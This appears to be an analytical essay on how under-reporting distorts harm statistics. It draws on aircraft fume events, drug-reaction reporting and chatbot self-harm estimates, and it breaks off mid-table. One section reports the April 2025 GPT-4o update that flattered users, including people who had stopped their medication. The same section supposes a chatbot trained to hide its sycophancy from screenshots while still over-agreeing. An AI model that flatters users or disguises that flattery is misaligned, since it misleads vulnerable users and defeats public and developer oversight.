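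The case had become the tribunal's longest hearing and still had no ruling in late September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Case of Aer Lingus pilot sacked over alleged ‘toxic fumes’ campaign* (2026). A win for O'Riordan would not establish that fumes injured him, nor would a loss establish that the air was clean. Whatever the ruling, other pilots have now seen a dispute about fumes take years.

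These cases can't show how many crew members stay silent. Tudor and O'Riordan both reported repeatedly, and a crew member too afraid to report would leave no case to study.

### An oil that smells less

A new aircraft oil may reduce reports by making leaks harder to notice. The chemical company Eastman, which designed Turbo Oil 2330 for auxiliary power units, accepts that turbine oil can get into cabin air. It promotes the oil's "inoffensive odor profile" as a way to reduce odour events and unplanned maintenance. The International Transport Workers' Federation, which represents transport unions, objects that less odour does not mean less exposure. On its August 2026 campaign page, *Flight crew have the right to breathe safe air at work*, the federation calls on aviation and labour authorities to investigate.

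Suppose oil gets into the cabin on 1,000 flights a year. Crews smell it on 600 of them and report one in five of those, or 120. If the airline switches to an oil that crews smell only half as often, and they still report one in five of the events they smell, they will report 60. The airline's records will show half as many events, even though just as much oil is getting into the cabin.

That is a reason to check, but the ITF offers no figures showing that reports have fallen. There are also arguments for Eastman's approach. If the concentrations are too low to make anyone ill, as the UK Committee on Toxicity thinks likely, the smell causes diverted flights and inspections for little benefit. And if expecting harm produces some of the symptoms, an oil that smells less could make fewer people ill.

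Airbus has a different way to reduce odours. Katz and colleagues report that an internal programme traced most cases on the A320 to leaks that entered through an air inlet on the aircraft's belly. Airbus proposed moving the inlet to the top on newly built aircraft, which it expected to cut cabin smells by 85%. If this works, reports will fall because less oil is getting in, whereas with the new oil they could fall simply because crews had stopped noticing it. Airlines could tell the difference by taking chemical samples from air ducts before and after a change, since these don't depend on anyone smelling the oil.

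### How many drug reactions go unreported

Medicine has measured under-reporting more carefully than aviation. Doctors in many countries can report suspected side effects to a national centre, and researchers can compare those reports with the reactions they find by examining patient records or following patients closely. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, which means about six of every 100 reactions were reported.

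The middle half of the estimates put the share of reactions that went unreported between 82% and 98%. That gives multipliers from under 6 to 50, so multiplying every count of reports by 17 would not reliably give the true number. Most serious reactions also went unreported. In five studies of general practice, the median unreported share was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95%.

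Doctors fail to report drug reactions for reasons similar to those that reduce reporting in aviation. *Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras, 2009) reviewed studies of what doctors and other health professionals know and believe about reporting. In 95% of the studies, under-reporting was associated with the belief that only severe reactions need reporting. It was associated with lack of time or interest in 77%, fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion in 72%, and the belief that nobody can tell whether the drug was responsible in 67%.

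That last belief would be a much bigger obstacle to reporting harm from chatbots, because doctors know that drugs have side effects and usually know which drug a patient took. A chatbot user may not suspect the chatbot, and their doctor may never ask about it. One could reasonably expect more than 94% of mild chatbot harm to go unreported, but nobody has measured the rate.

To calculate an under-reporting rate, researchers need a list of real reactions to compare with the reports. They can compile one for a known side effect, but for aerotoxic syndrome or chatbot-induced loneliness they would first have to decide which cases the product caused, which is the question in dispute. They can still measure under-reporting of something observable, such as a strong smell on a flight or distress after a conversation, without deciding what caused it.

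### What the news leaves out

Public collections of AI incidents depend heavily on journalists, so a harm usually has to interest an editor before it is recorded.

Editors' choices can badly distort how common different harms appear. *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (Combs and Slovic, 1979) compared coverage in two American newspapers with mortality statistics. Diseases killed about 100 times as many people as murders did, yet the papers ran about three times as many articles about murders as about diseases. This can happen even when every article is accurate, because a murder, with its victim and date, is usually easier to make into a news story than heart disease is.

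The 1,331 incidents involving children and AI that Jiao and colleagues collected went through a similar filter. A suicide followed by a lawsuit passes this filter easily, because court papers name the product and quote the conversations.

News reports can also become less frequent while cases increase. Editors may publish the first report of a delusion that a chatbot encouraged but lose interest by the fiftieth, and a database built on their articles would then show a decline. After a prominent lawsuit, the count can rise because reporters look for older cases that nobody had thought to publish.

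Famous products probably also attract more coverage than obscure ones. An app with a few thousand lonely users could do much more harm per user than ChatGPT and never appear in a newspaper.

### The flattering chatbot of April 2025

One widespread fault did come to light quickly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Over the weekend people posted screenshots of it praising absurd business plans and applauding users who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday 28 April.

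OpenAI's own checks had not stopped the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had done well in automated tests and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the tests OpenAI used to approve releases did not include one for sycophancy, and it released the update.

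Users caught the AI's flattery because it was easy to share. A single screenshot could show it, the change from the previous week was obvious, and many of the answers were funny. The people who posted them had generally seen through the flattery, so the most useful reports came from users it had not fooled. Users who believed the AI when it called their business plan brilliant had no reason to complain.

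If ChatGPT had instead become slightly more agreeable each month for a year, no screenshot would have looked strange and there would have been no single update to withdraw. The quick response in April 2025 is evidence that public complaint can expose a sudden and ridiculous change, but it is poor evidence that users would notice a slow one. The screenshots also did not show how many people the flattery had harmed.

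ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons already gave users a way to send feedback, but they may have made sycophancy worse. OpenAI had added a training signal based on those ratings and concluded that it had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The buttons recorded whether people liked an answer. Because people often like flattery, their satisfaction can be a warning sign of this kind of harm, but a satisfaction rating can't show when it is.

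The withdrawal also gave companies an incentive like the one behind the low-odour oil. A developer could train a chatbot to avoid the extravagant praise that looks bad in a screenshot, while it still agreed with people more than it should. Complaints would then fall even if the chatbot influenced users as much as before.

### Reporting systems and their costs

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) offers a framework for designing better reporting channels, based on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. The framework covers seven choices: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, whether to include near misses as well as actual harm, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made.

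A regulator that wants to punish companies needs names and evidence. If the goal is to learn about faults early, it helps to let people report anonymously to a recipient with no power to punish. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System works roughly this way. It has collected confidential, voluntary reports since 1976 and holds more than one million, according to AI Analytics. NASA removes the reporter's identity before adding a report to the database, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days.

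Confidentiality makes contested harm harder to research. Once NASA has removed the name from a report, nobody can ask a flight attendant a year later whether the headaches went away, or check whether three reports came from the same person. An independent body could keep the names separately and contact people when necessary, but reporters would have to trust that body with their identities. Chatbot reports are harder to anonymise because the useful evidence is the conversation, which may contain the user's medical history and the names of relatives.

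Confidentiality also doesn't help someone whose employer already knows who complained, as both Tudor's and O'Riordan's did. Employment law has to protect these people. It should cover those who report honestly but turn out to be wrong, because nobody can be certain about a contested cause. This would make it harder for employers to act against the few who make reckless accusations. California's SB 53 protects certain AI company employees who disclose catastrophic risks. An employee who thought a chatbot was making millions of people slightly lonelier would have a harder time qualifying for that protection.

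Ordinary users have less to fear from an employer, but they may be embarrassed or worry about losing access to a chatbot they depend on. A button inside the conversation would make reporting much easier, and it could attach the model version and, with the user's permission, the relevant messages. The report should record what happened to the user separately from whether they liked the answer. Parents, teachers and doctors should also be able to report, since they may notice harm before the user does.

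A company can't measure harm by counting clicks on a report button, because moving the button from a menu to the main screen might triple the reports without any change in harm. The company would also control both the button and the reports, unless it had to send copies of the reports to an outside body.

Mandatory reporting would require companies to share bad news they would rather keep private, but it works best when the event is easy to define. If a company faces a penalty, its lawyers will read the definition narrowly and report only what it requires. Voluntary reports can include vague suspicions and near misses, where diffuse harms are likely to appear first, but they come only from people who feel strongly enough to write. US aviation has had both mandatory and voluntary reporting for decades, yet journalists still had to compile the fume event counts themselves. A reporting system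 also needs someone whose job is to read the reports and publish what they contain.

If 1 in 10,000 of a large chatbot's 1.2 billion weekly users pressed the button, the company would receive 120,000 reports a week. At 500 reports per person per week, assessing them all would take 240 people. Having a language model sort the reports, much as the Journal did with the FAA's, would be cheaper. People could then check a random sample of both the reports it selected and the ones it set aside.

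## Telling more harm from more use and more reporting

When reports of harm double, the product may have become more harmful. But it may also have gained users, or the people it harms may have become readier to complain. Some reports will also be mistaken, so the earlier formula needs an extra term:

expected reports = (exposure × harm rate × reporting probability) + mistaken reports

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users. In one month it harms 1% of them, and 4% of those harmed report it. Another 10 users report harm it didn't cause, so the company receives 50 reports. The next month it receives 100. The increase could be due entirely to more users, a higher rate of harm, a higher rate of reporting among harmed users, or more mistaken reports.

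| What changed | Users | People harmed | Share who report | Genuine reports | Mistaken reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first month) | 100,000 | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Twice as many users | 200,000 | 2,000 | 4% | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| A higher harm rate | 100,000 | 2,250 | 4% | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| More reporting | 100,000 | 1,000 | 9% | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| More mistaken blame | 100,000 | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 60 | 100 |

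Reports of harm from a chatbot can double in a month for different reasons. If the number of users doubled, the chatbot is no more dangerous than before, although it harms twice as many people. If the harm rate rose, something is wrong with the product. If people only became more likely to report harm, the chatbot harms as many people as it did a month earlier.

Dividing reports by exposure corrects for growth in use, but not for growth in reporting. Katz and colleagues found that reported fume events in the US rose from 12 to 108 per million departures. Extra flying can't explain this ninefold rise, because the rate already accounts for the number of flights. But the rise could come from nine times as many leaks per departure, or from three times as many, each three times as likely to enter the FAA's files.

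### The Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737

Comparing two kinds of aircraft over the same years removes the effect of anything that influences all reports equally, such as the FAA's 2024 guidance. The Airbus A320 and Boeing 737 families suit this comparison because they are the two most common types in the US fleet and do similar work.

Airbus aircraft accounted for about 61% of the fume incidents reported in 2024, nearly three times as many as Boeing's, according to CBS News' *Fume incidents on airplanes raise health concerns for passengers, crew members*. That figure isn't adjusted for how many aircraft of each make were flying. Anderson (2025), who works for a US flight attendants' union, took fleet size into account in *Lessons Learned from Official Airline Reports of Onboard Fumes and Smoke*, which classified four years of airline reports from between 2018 and 2023. The A320 family made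 up 20% of the fleet but had 80% of the fume events, while the 737 family made up 27% of the fleet and had 3%. A320s therefore had about 36 times as many reported fume events per aircraft as 737s.

Reporting habits could account for much of that gap. When she checked three airlines' internal records for 2024 against the FAA's files, she found that all three had failed to report some events. One had reported 13% of its events and another 78%. An airline that flies only 737s reportedly files a report only when mechanics confirm a defect. In an extreme case, if every A320 operator reported 78% of its events and every 737 operator 13%, reporting alone would create a sixfold gap. Even after accounting for that, the A320 would still have about six times as many events.

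Reports of other smells provide a second check. A320s also had about three times as many reports per aircraft of smoke and odours that she did not class as oil or hydraulic fluid, though there is no obvious reason why their ovens, fans and wiring should fail much more often. If that difference came entirely from more diligent reporting, and the same diligence applied to oil, the 36-fold gap would shrink to about twelvefold. This correction is too large if some of those other smells were unrecognised oil fumes, as they may have been.

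Comparing the two aircraft within one airline is better still, because the same managers and reporting rules cover both. Katz and colleagues did this for the three largest US airlines with mixed fleets. In 2024, the rate of fume reports on their A320s was more than seven times the rate on their 737s. For reporting alone to explain this, an event on an A320 would have to be more than seven times as likely to reach the FAA as one on a 737 at the same airline. Even if the airlines reported every A320 event, they would have to be reporting fewer than one in seven 737 events.

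That is a large difference within one company, but it is possible. Pilots usually fly one type of aircraft at a time, so A320 pilots may have learned from colleagues to recognise the smell. Mechanics may also record the same odour differently because the manufacturers' maintenance manuals differ. Flight attendants often work on both types, so comparing only their reports would remove some of these doubts.

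### Repeated smells on one aircraft

Growing awareness among crews should increase reports across the whole fleet, whereas a leak can cause repeated fume events on the same aircraft until somebody fixes it. Katz and colleagues found that the number of aircraft with more than one fume event within 30 days rose from about six a year between 2010 and 2017 to nearly 45 a year between 2017 and 2024. One A320 had six fume events in a month.

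Some repeats would happen by chance. Anderson's counts imply about 570 reports a year on about 1,500 A320s. If those reports were spread randomly across the aircraft, about 17 pairs of reports a year would involve the same aircraft within 30 days. The actual number was well above that, which suggests particular aircraft had persistent faults.

Crews can also create clusters of reports, because a pilot who reads in an aircraft's log that the previous crew smelled oil is more likely to notice a faint odour. An airline that reports only confirmed defects will rarely report repeats, because mechanics usually fix a defect once it is confirmed. These effects may partly explain why one A320 in Anderson's data had 48 fume events in four years, while no 737 had more than three.

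Airbus's decision to relax its inspection rule may also have increased repeats. If an airline no longer has to deal with a weak smell immediately, one leak can produce several reports. Reports then rise faster than leaks, but people on board still breathe the fumes each time. According to Katz and colleagues, Airbus knew that the change would probably increase the number of incidents.

A320s therefore probably do have more fume events than 737s, perhaps several times more, but a 36-fold difference is probably far too high. The difference may also be fairly recent. The Kansas State study, *Characterization of the frequency and nature of bleed air contamination events*, found that rates varied substantially between models in 2007–2012, but that events were spread across nearly all the common ones. Its broader definition could have hidden a concentration of oil leaks. Katz and colleagues report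 that the frequency of incidents on A320s at JetBlue and Spirit, which fly mostly Airbus aircraft, rose by 660% between 2016 and 2024.

Repairs could provide stronger evidence. In September 2025 Delta told CBS News that it was replacing the auxiliary power units on its A320s and had finished about 80% of the work. If reports then decline for the A320s but not for Delta's 737s, the old units were probably leaking.

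### A question that can be counted

Airlines know how many flights each aircraft makes, but outside analysts of AI usually have to estimate exposure as well as harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to do this with public data.

The analyst first writes a question that specifies four things (SORT): the *subject* at risk, the *opportunity* for harm, the *risk event* to be counted and the *timeframe*. For example, the analyst could replace "Are chatbots bad for students?" with "Among US secondary school students who use a chatbot for homework, how many fail their final exam each year?" The answer still wouldn't show whether the chatbot caused the failures.

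A question can also be too narrow. For a question about chatbot-assisted teenage suicides, an incident database will contain few full matches and many partial ones, such as cases where an adult died or a teenager survived an attempt. Mengesha and colleagues say analysts should consider revising the question when a high proportion of matches are partial.

The analyst then estimates exposure and harm for two consecutive periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

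- **Tier 1:** direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
- **Tier 2:** a calculation that combines partial sources, such as surveys, web traffic and company statements.
- **Tier 3:** a plausible range from experts, when public figures can't support even a rough estimate.
- **Tier 4:** no estimate. The analyst abstains if the experts can't agree or if their range spans more than a factor of 100.

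Confidence in the result is only as high as confidence in its weakest estimate. Declining to classify a harm when data is lacking helps keep people from mistaking a lack of data for a lack of harm. For example, Mengesha and colleagues decline to classify wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. Campaigners have documented only a few such arrests a year, while US federal agencies alone ran about 60,000 searches over roughly five years. The true number of wrongful arrests could lie almost anywhere between those figures.

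If the analyst can estimate both trends, the result falls into one of four classes:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm rate rising** | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |
| **Harm rate falling** | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue the present approach |

These classes describe the direction in which harm is changing, not how large it is, so a product classed as "receding" can harm a million people a year while one classed as "escalating" harms ten. "Mitigating" is especially easy to misread, because total harm still rises if exposure grows faster than the harm rate falls.

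### Suicidal conversations with chatbots

The main worked example concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. The two periods are 2024 and 2025.

There is no public count of these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues made Tier 2 estimates, mostly from figures that OpenAI published in October 2025. OpenAI found that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also published how often different models gave desired responses in difficult conversations of this kind.

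To estimate exposure, they started with the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed that 18% were in the United States and scaled the result up using ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end. Applying OpenAI's 0.15% to those figures gives about 51,000 relevant conversations a week, rising to 365,000. The yearly totals were about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

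For harm, they take OpenAI's scores to mean that 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after GPT-5's release, and 8% from October, after an update.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with undesired responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harm rate | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

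The harm rate in 2025 was therefore about 0.56 of its 2024 level, even though the number of conversations that went wrong rose by 1.6 million. Mengesha and colleagues print the fraction upside down, as "3/1.7 = 0.55", when the growth in harm should be divided by the growth in exposure. Their conclusion that the rate fell is still correct, and they classify the trend as mitigating.

### How sure the classification is

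To allow for errors in the four estimates, they also ran a simulation in which the analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 on an estimate of 4 million means a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 2 million and 8 million. They used a factor of 2 for both harm estimates and 1.5 for both exposure estimates.

The program draws a random value for each estimate from a log-normal distribution, in which half the estimate is as likely as double. It then calculates the two trends, assigns a class and repeats the process many times. A draw is unclassifiable if either trend changes by less than about 5%. The final weights were 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

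The method calculates these weights from the share of draws in each class, then makes a deduction because the draws disagree about whether the harm rate rose or fell. With those inputs, about 82% of draws come out as mitigating, 14% as escalating and 4% as unclassifiable. The method subtracts the 14% in which the rate rose from the 82% in which it fell, splits the remaining 68% between the mitigating and escalating classes in proportion to their shares, and counts everything else as unclassifiable. This is a cautious way to present the result, but "58.6% mitigating" does not mean a 58.6% chance that the harm rate fell.

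The weights also depend heavily on the uncertainty factors, which Mengesha and colleagues describe as rough estimates. If the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of 4 instead of 2, the weights would be about 31% for mitigating, 57% for unclassifiable and 12% for escalating.

The harm rate for driverless cars fell by almost the same amount as for the chatbots, but the evidence was much stronger. US companies must report certain crashes, and the authorities recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. Mengesha and colleagues gave the crash counts an uncertainty factor of only 1.1 because reporting was mandatory, and the weight for "mitigating" was 91%.

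### Testing the chatbot result

The simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, but Mengesha and colleagues used their exposure estimate to calculate harm. If they overestimated the number of users by 20% in every month, both estimates are 20% too high and the harm rate doesn't change. The fall from 60% to 33% comes from OpenAI's own test scores, averaged over each year's conversations. Readers who trust those scores should be more confident that the rate fell than the simulation suggests, but there is little reason to believe it fell if the scores are unreliable.

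The scores warrant caution. OpenAI presented some of them only in charts or relative to other models, and gave none for models before GPT-4o. The test used difficult conversations, so chatbots may do better in ordinary ones. They may also do worse in very long ones, where the older models' responses deteriorated more. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI holds the conversations.

Applying the scores to every chatbot is another big assumption, because ChatGPT's share of use fell over the period and Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers and designed to be agreeable, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users. But the harm rate would have fallen even if other companies hadn't improved. If ChatGPT had two-thirds of the relevant conversations in 2025 and every other chatbot stayed at 60% undesired responses, the total for 2025 would be about 5.1 million instead of 4 million,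 and the harm rate would be about 0.7 of its earlier level.

The exposure estimate assumes that 0.15% of users had such conversations throughout both years, although OpenAI published the figure only once. The share may have changed as people got used to asking chatbots about their health. In a December 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share in 2024. The 0.15% also covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it leaves out many people who sought help with milder thoughts of self-harm.

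Comparing whole years hides the biggest change. With the same assumptions, chatbots gave about 31,000 undesired responses a week in January 2024. The number rose to roughly 145,000 in July 2025 as use grew, then fell to about 29,000 in December after the newer models arrived. The annual total rose even though the weekly total ended slightly lower than it started. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and reversal within a period, though quarterly estimates would have shown this one.

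Finally, the estimates count bad responses, not injured people. Many people who receive a dangerous reply will come to no harm, and someone may attempt suicide after a chatbot has responded well. The 4 million undesired responses in 2025 therefore can't be converted into a number of injuries or deaths. A 44% fall in the rate of bad responses also might not reduce injuries by 44%, since the bad responses that remain could be the most dangerous ones.

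### When one entry swamps the count

Incident databases can set a minimum for the harm, but only if each entry represents roughly what the analyst wants to count. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AI Incident Database for cases that matched their question and estimate how many harms each entry contained. It found two matching entries in 2024, with two harms in total, and 12 in 2025, with between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

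Nearly all of that increase came from two entries. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. The other ten entries were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and a warning from the American Psychological Association.

The trend in the database therefore depends on what is counted. Individual cases rose threefold, from two to six, and entries rose sixfold, but the estimated number of harms rose at least 5,000-fold. The largest figure is the least meaningful, because a user who shows signs of suicidal thinking may have had such thoughts before using the chatbot. If analysts count these signs as harm, a company that publishes its figures will also look far more dangerous than one that doesn't.

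Adding a population estimate to a list of individual cases makes the total meaningless. An analyst can avoid this by counting individual cases, safety tests and statements about whole populations separately, and using population estimates to calculate exposure or harm.

### When reporting bias cancels

Even very poor reporting can reveal a trend if it stays equally poor. Leaving mistaken reports aside, the change in reports between two years is the product of three changes:

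change in reports = change in exposure × change in harm rate × change in reporting probability

If harmed people report the same share of events in both years, whether 6% or 60%, the last term is 1 and drops out. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that trends are more robust than totals, as long as analysts measure both periods the same way.

Mistaken reports weaken the cancellation. In the first month of the earlier example, the company received 40 genuine reports and 10 mistaken ones. If the harm rate then halved, it would receive 20 genuine reports and still about 10 mistaken ones, so the total would fall by 40%, not 50%. If a larger share of reports were mistaken, the total could barely fall even after a real improvement.

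Publicity can make harm appear to rise when it is falling. Suppose a company halves its chatbot's harm rate, but a widely reported lawsuit makes harmed users three times as likely to come forward. Reports will rise by half. The lawsuit may also prompt more people to blame the chatbot mistakenly, which would increase the total further. This problem is common because companies often improve their products after a scandal, just when reporting is rising.

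News coverage can greatly inflate the counts in the OECD's incident monitor. Mengesha and colleagues found eight entries that matched their self-harm question in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025. The monitor groups articles about the same event only if they appear within about four days of each other, so a report on a lawsuit or a long feature published months after a death can be counted as a new incident.

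Publicity can also affect reports about one product more than another. Katz and colleagues named the A320 as the worst-affected aircraft in September 2025. Since then, A320 crews have had more reason than 737 crews to report a faint smell, even at the same airline. Comparing the two aircraft was therefore more reliable in 2024 than it is likely to be in later years.

An analyst can check whether publicity has increased reporting by looking at harms the publicity didn't mention. If reports of oil smells double after a news story about them while reports of burnt food and faulty wiring stay the same, crews have not simply become more willing to report everything. They may still have become more willing to report oil smells, so the check can't rule out an effect of publicity.

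Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and data from the companies to find harms that are too private or too slight for people to report. News coverage can also change survey answers, so surveyors should ask people what happened to them before mentioning the chatbot.

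## Finding signals in reports and conversation logs

Analysts can compare one year with another only once somebody has decided which harm to count. Drug regulators often start earlier than that, with reports about thousands of medicines and no particular suspicion. They may not know how many people took each medicine or what share of side effects doctors reported. But they can check whether one complaint makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. This is disproportionality analysis, and it begins by sorting the reports into four cells:

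| | Reports of the suspected harm | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Product of interest | a | b |
| All other products | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the two rows:

proportional reporting ratio = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Suppose a public body collects complaints about all chatbots. It has 400 reports about chatbot X, 40 of which describe dependence, and 4,000 about other chatbots, 100 of which describe dependence. Dependence makes up 10% of the reports about X and 2.5% of the rest, so the ratio is 4. These figures easily meet a common rule of thumb in drug safety, which counts a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if there are at least three reports and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation.

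The method doesn't require a count of users, and it cancels out general differences in how readily people report problems. If X's users complained twice as readily about everything, a and b would both double and the ratio would stay at 4. Similar reasoning supported dividing the A320's 36-fold excess of oil fume reports by its threefold excess of reports about other smells.

The ratio depends partly on how many other complaints X receives, so a ratio of 4 does not mean that X's users are four times as likely to become dependent. If engineers fixed the faults behind 200 of X's other complaints, 40 of the remaining 200 reports would be about dependence. The ratio would double to 8, although no more users had become dependent.

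### Publicity, masking and missing comparisons

Events outside the product can distort the ratio just as badly. In the last three rows of this table, X affects its users exactly as it did in the first:

| What happens | Dependence reports about X | Dependence reports about other chatbots | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 40 of 400 | 100 of 4,000 | 4.0 |
| A news story prompts 60 more X users to report dependence | 100 of 460 | 100 of 4,000 | 8.7 |
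| A login failure brings X 3,600 unrelated complaints | 40 of 4,000 | 100 of 4,000 | 0.4 |
| A scandal brings a rival chatbot 1,000 reports of dependence | 40 of 400 | 1,100 of 5,000 | 0.45 |

The login failure and the rival's scandal both mask the signal. Analysts can unmask it by excluding the login complaints or the reports about the rival and recalculating, but only if they notice the problem. The effect of publicity is harder to remove, because the extra reports look like the earlier ones and some of them are probably genuine. Comparing reports from before and after the story helps a little.

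The lack of a comparison product is a more basic problem for chatbots. If every chatbot flatters its users to the same degree and makes the same share of them dependent, each will have a ratio near 1. The method finds a product that stands out from the others, so it can miss a harm that the whole industry causes. Analysts could compare chatbots with search engines or video games instead, but people have different complaints about those products.

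A chatbot's raw share of harm reports can mean little. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts of mental harm that people had sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. ChatGPT featured in 126 of them (68.1%), which the researchers note may simply reflect its market share. The proportional reporting ratio can't correct for this, because the group's form asked only about mental harm. With no other complaints, b and d are both zero and the ratio is 1 for every chatbot.

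ChatGPT's share also depended on who filled in the form, at 58% among people describing their own experience and 79% among relatives, friends and others describing someone else's. The form for this second group listed ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI by name and grouped all other products under "Other", which may have affected the answers. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary signal detection and make no claims about prevalence or causation.

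### Groups that file more than their share

If analysts know who uses a product, they can look for a signal without comparing the product with others. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) proposed comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. Their test flags a group when the first share is more than a chosen multiple, β, of the second. A group could be men under 30 or everyone who received a particular software version.

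The test can reveal something about harm only if the analyst assumes a limit on how differently groups report. Suppose a group makes up 20% of users and files 35% of reports, which is 1.75 times its share. A member of the group is then 1.75 times as likely to file a report as the average user:

share of reports ÷ share of users = chance of a report in the group ÷ average chance of a report

Each chance of a report is the chance of harm multiplied by the number of reports per harm. That number includes mistaken reports, so it covers both people who stay silent and people who blame the product wrongly. Dividing the group's figures by the average gives:

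share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk here is the group's chance of harm divided by the average user's. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the average number. If the left side is at least β and relative reporting is at most b, then:

relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

In Dai and colleagues' example, β is 1.75 and no group over-reports by more than 25%, so b (unrelated to the cell b in the earlier table) is 1.25. The group's relative risk is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, so its members suffer harm at least 40% more often than the average user. But if the group might over-report by a factor of 2, the bound falls to 0.875, and the reports are no evidence of extra risk.

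Nobody can estimate b from the reports alone, and in a contested case the two sides will disagree about it. Suppose crew members make up 4% of the people on board and file 80% of the reports of illness after fume events, 20 times their share. Someone who thinks crews over-report tenfold would conclude that their risk is at least twice the average, while someone who thinks they over-report twentyfold would see no sign of extra risk. Neither figure is absurd, since crews have reporting channels that passengers lack.

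A chatbot company could make b more predictable by giving a new version to a random fifth of its users. The two groups should then have similar reporting habits, at least until people learn which version they have. Even so, the test can detect only unequal harm. If the chatbot makes all users slightly lonelier to the same degree, whatever their age, sex or version, no group will stand out.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

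An analyst who wants an early warning will check the reports every week, or even after each new report. But ordinary significance tests are designed for a single check. If each check on its own has a 5% false-alarm rate, an analyst who checks ten times as equal batches of data arrive has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. After 50 checks, the chance is about 32%. If the checks never stop, a false alarm is certain, because a random fluctuation will eventually exceed the test's threshold.

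Dai and colleagues avoid this with tests whose false-alarm rate covers the whole monitoring period, however often anyone looks. One of them works like a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, before each report arrives, that it will come from a certain group. The group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, so the odds are fair if the group files 20% of reports. With one possible stake, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8 and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group really does file 20% of reports, the gambler breaks even on average:

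(0.2 × 1.8) + (0.8 × 0.8) = 1

In a fair game, a gambler has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever turning $1 into $10. An analyst can therefore check the total after every report, raise an alarm when it reaches $10, and still have no more than a 10% chance of a false alarm. If the group actually files half of the reports, the total grows by about 20% per report and reaches $10 after about 13 reports. The real test adjusts the stake as reports come in.

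Watching many groups at once creates more chances for a false alarm, so the target has to rise. With 29 groups it is $290, which the same gambler would reach after about 31 reports, only about 18 reports later than with one group.

### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried their tests on a now well-established side effect of COVID-19 vaccines, a higher risk of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) among young men. They replayed the myocarditis reports that VAERS, the US vaccine safety database, had received in 2021, and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β set to 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and males aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. With β set to 3, it flagged the same groups on 5 April and 15 May. Studies that identified young men as the most affected group came later.

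The replay partly relied on hindsight, because the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis, although doctors' case reports in early 2021 could have prompted the same choice. They also had to assume that no group filed mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate of all reports. Myocarditis is also a medical diagnosis, unlike a slight loss of confidence in one's own decisions.

Their second experiment used data in which they could check whether the flagged groups had really suffered more harm. They took 2019 mortgage applications to three large US lenders and counted it as harm when a lender refused someone whose debts were low relative to their income. They divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Because nobody had filed reports, they simulated three patterns of reporting. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings:

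| Who reports | Reports before the first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of the flagged group | Reports before the first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
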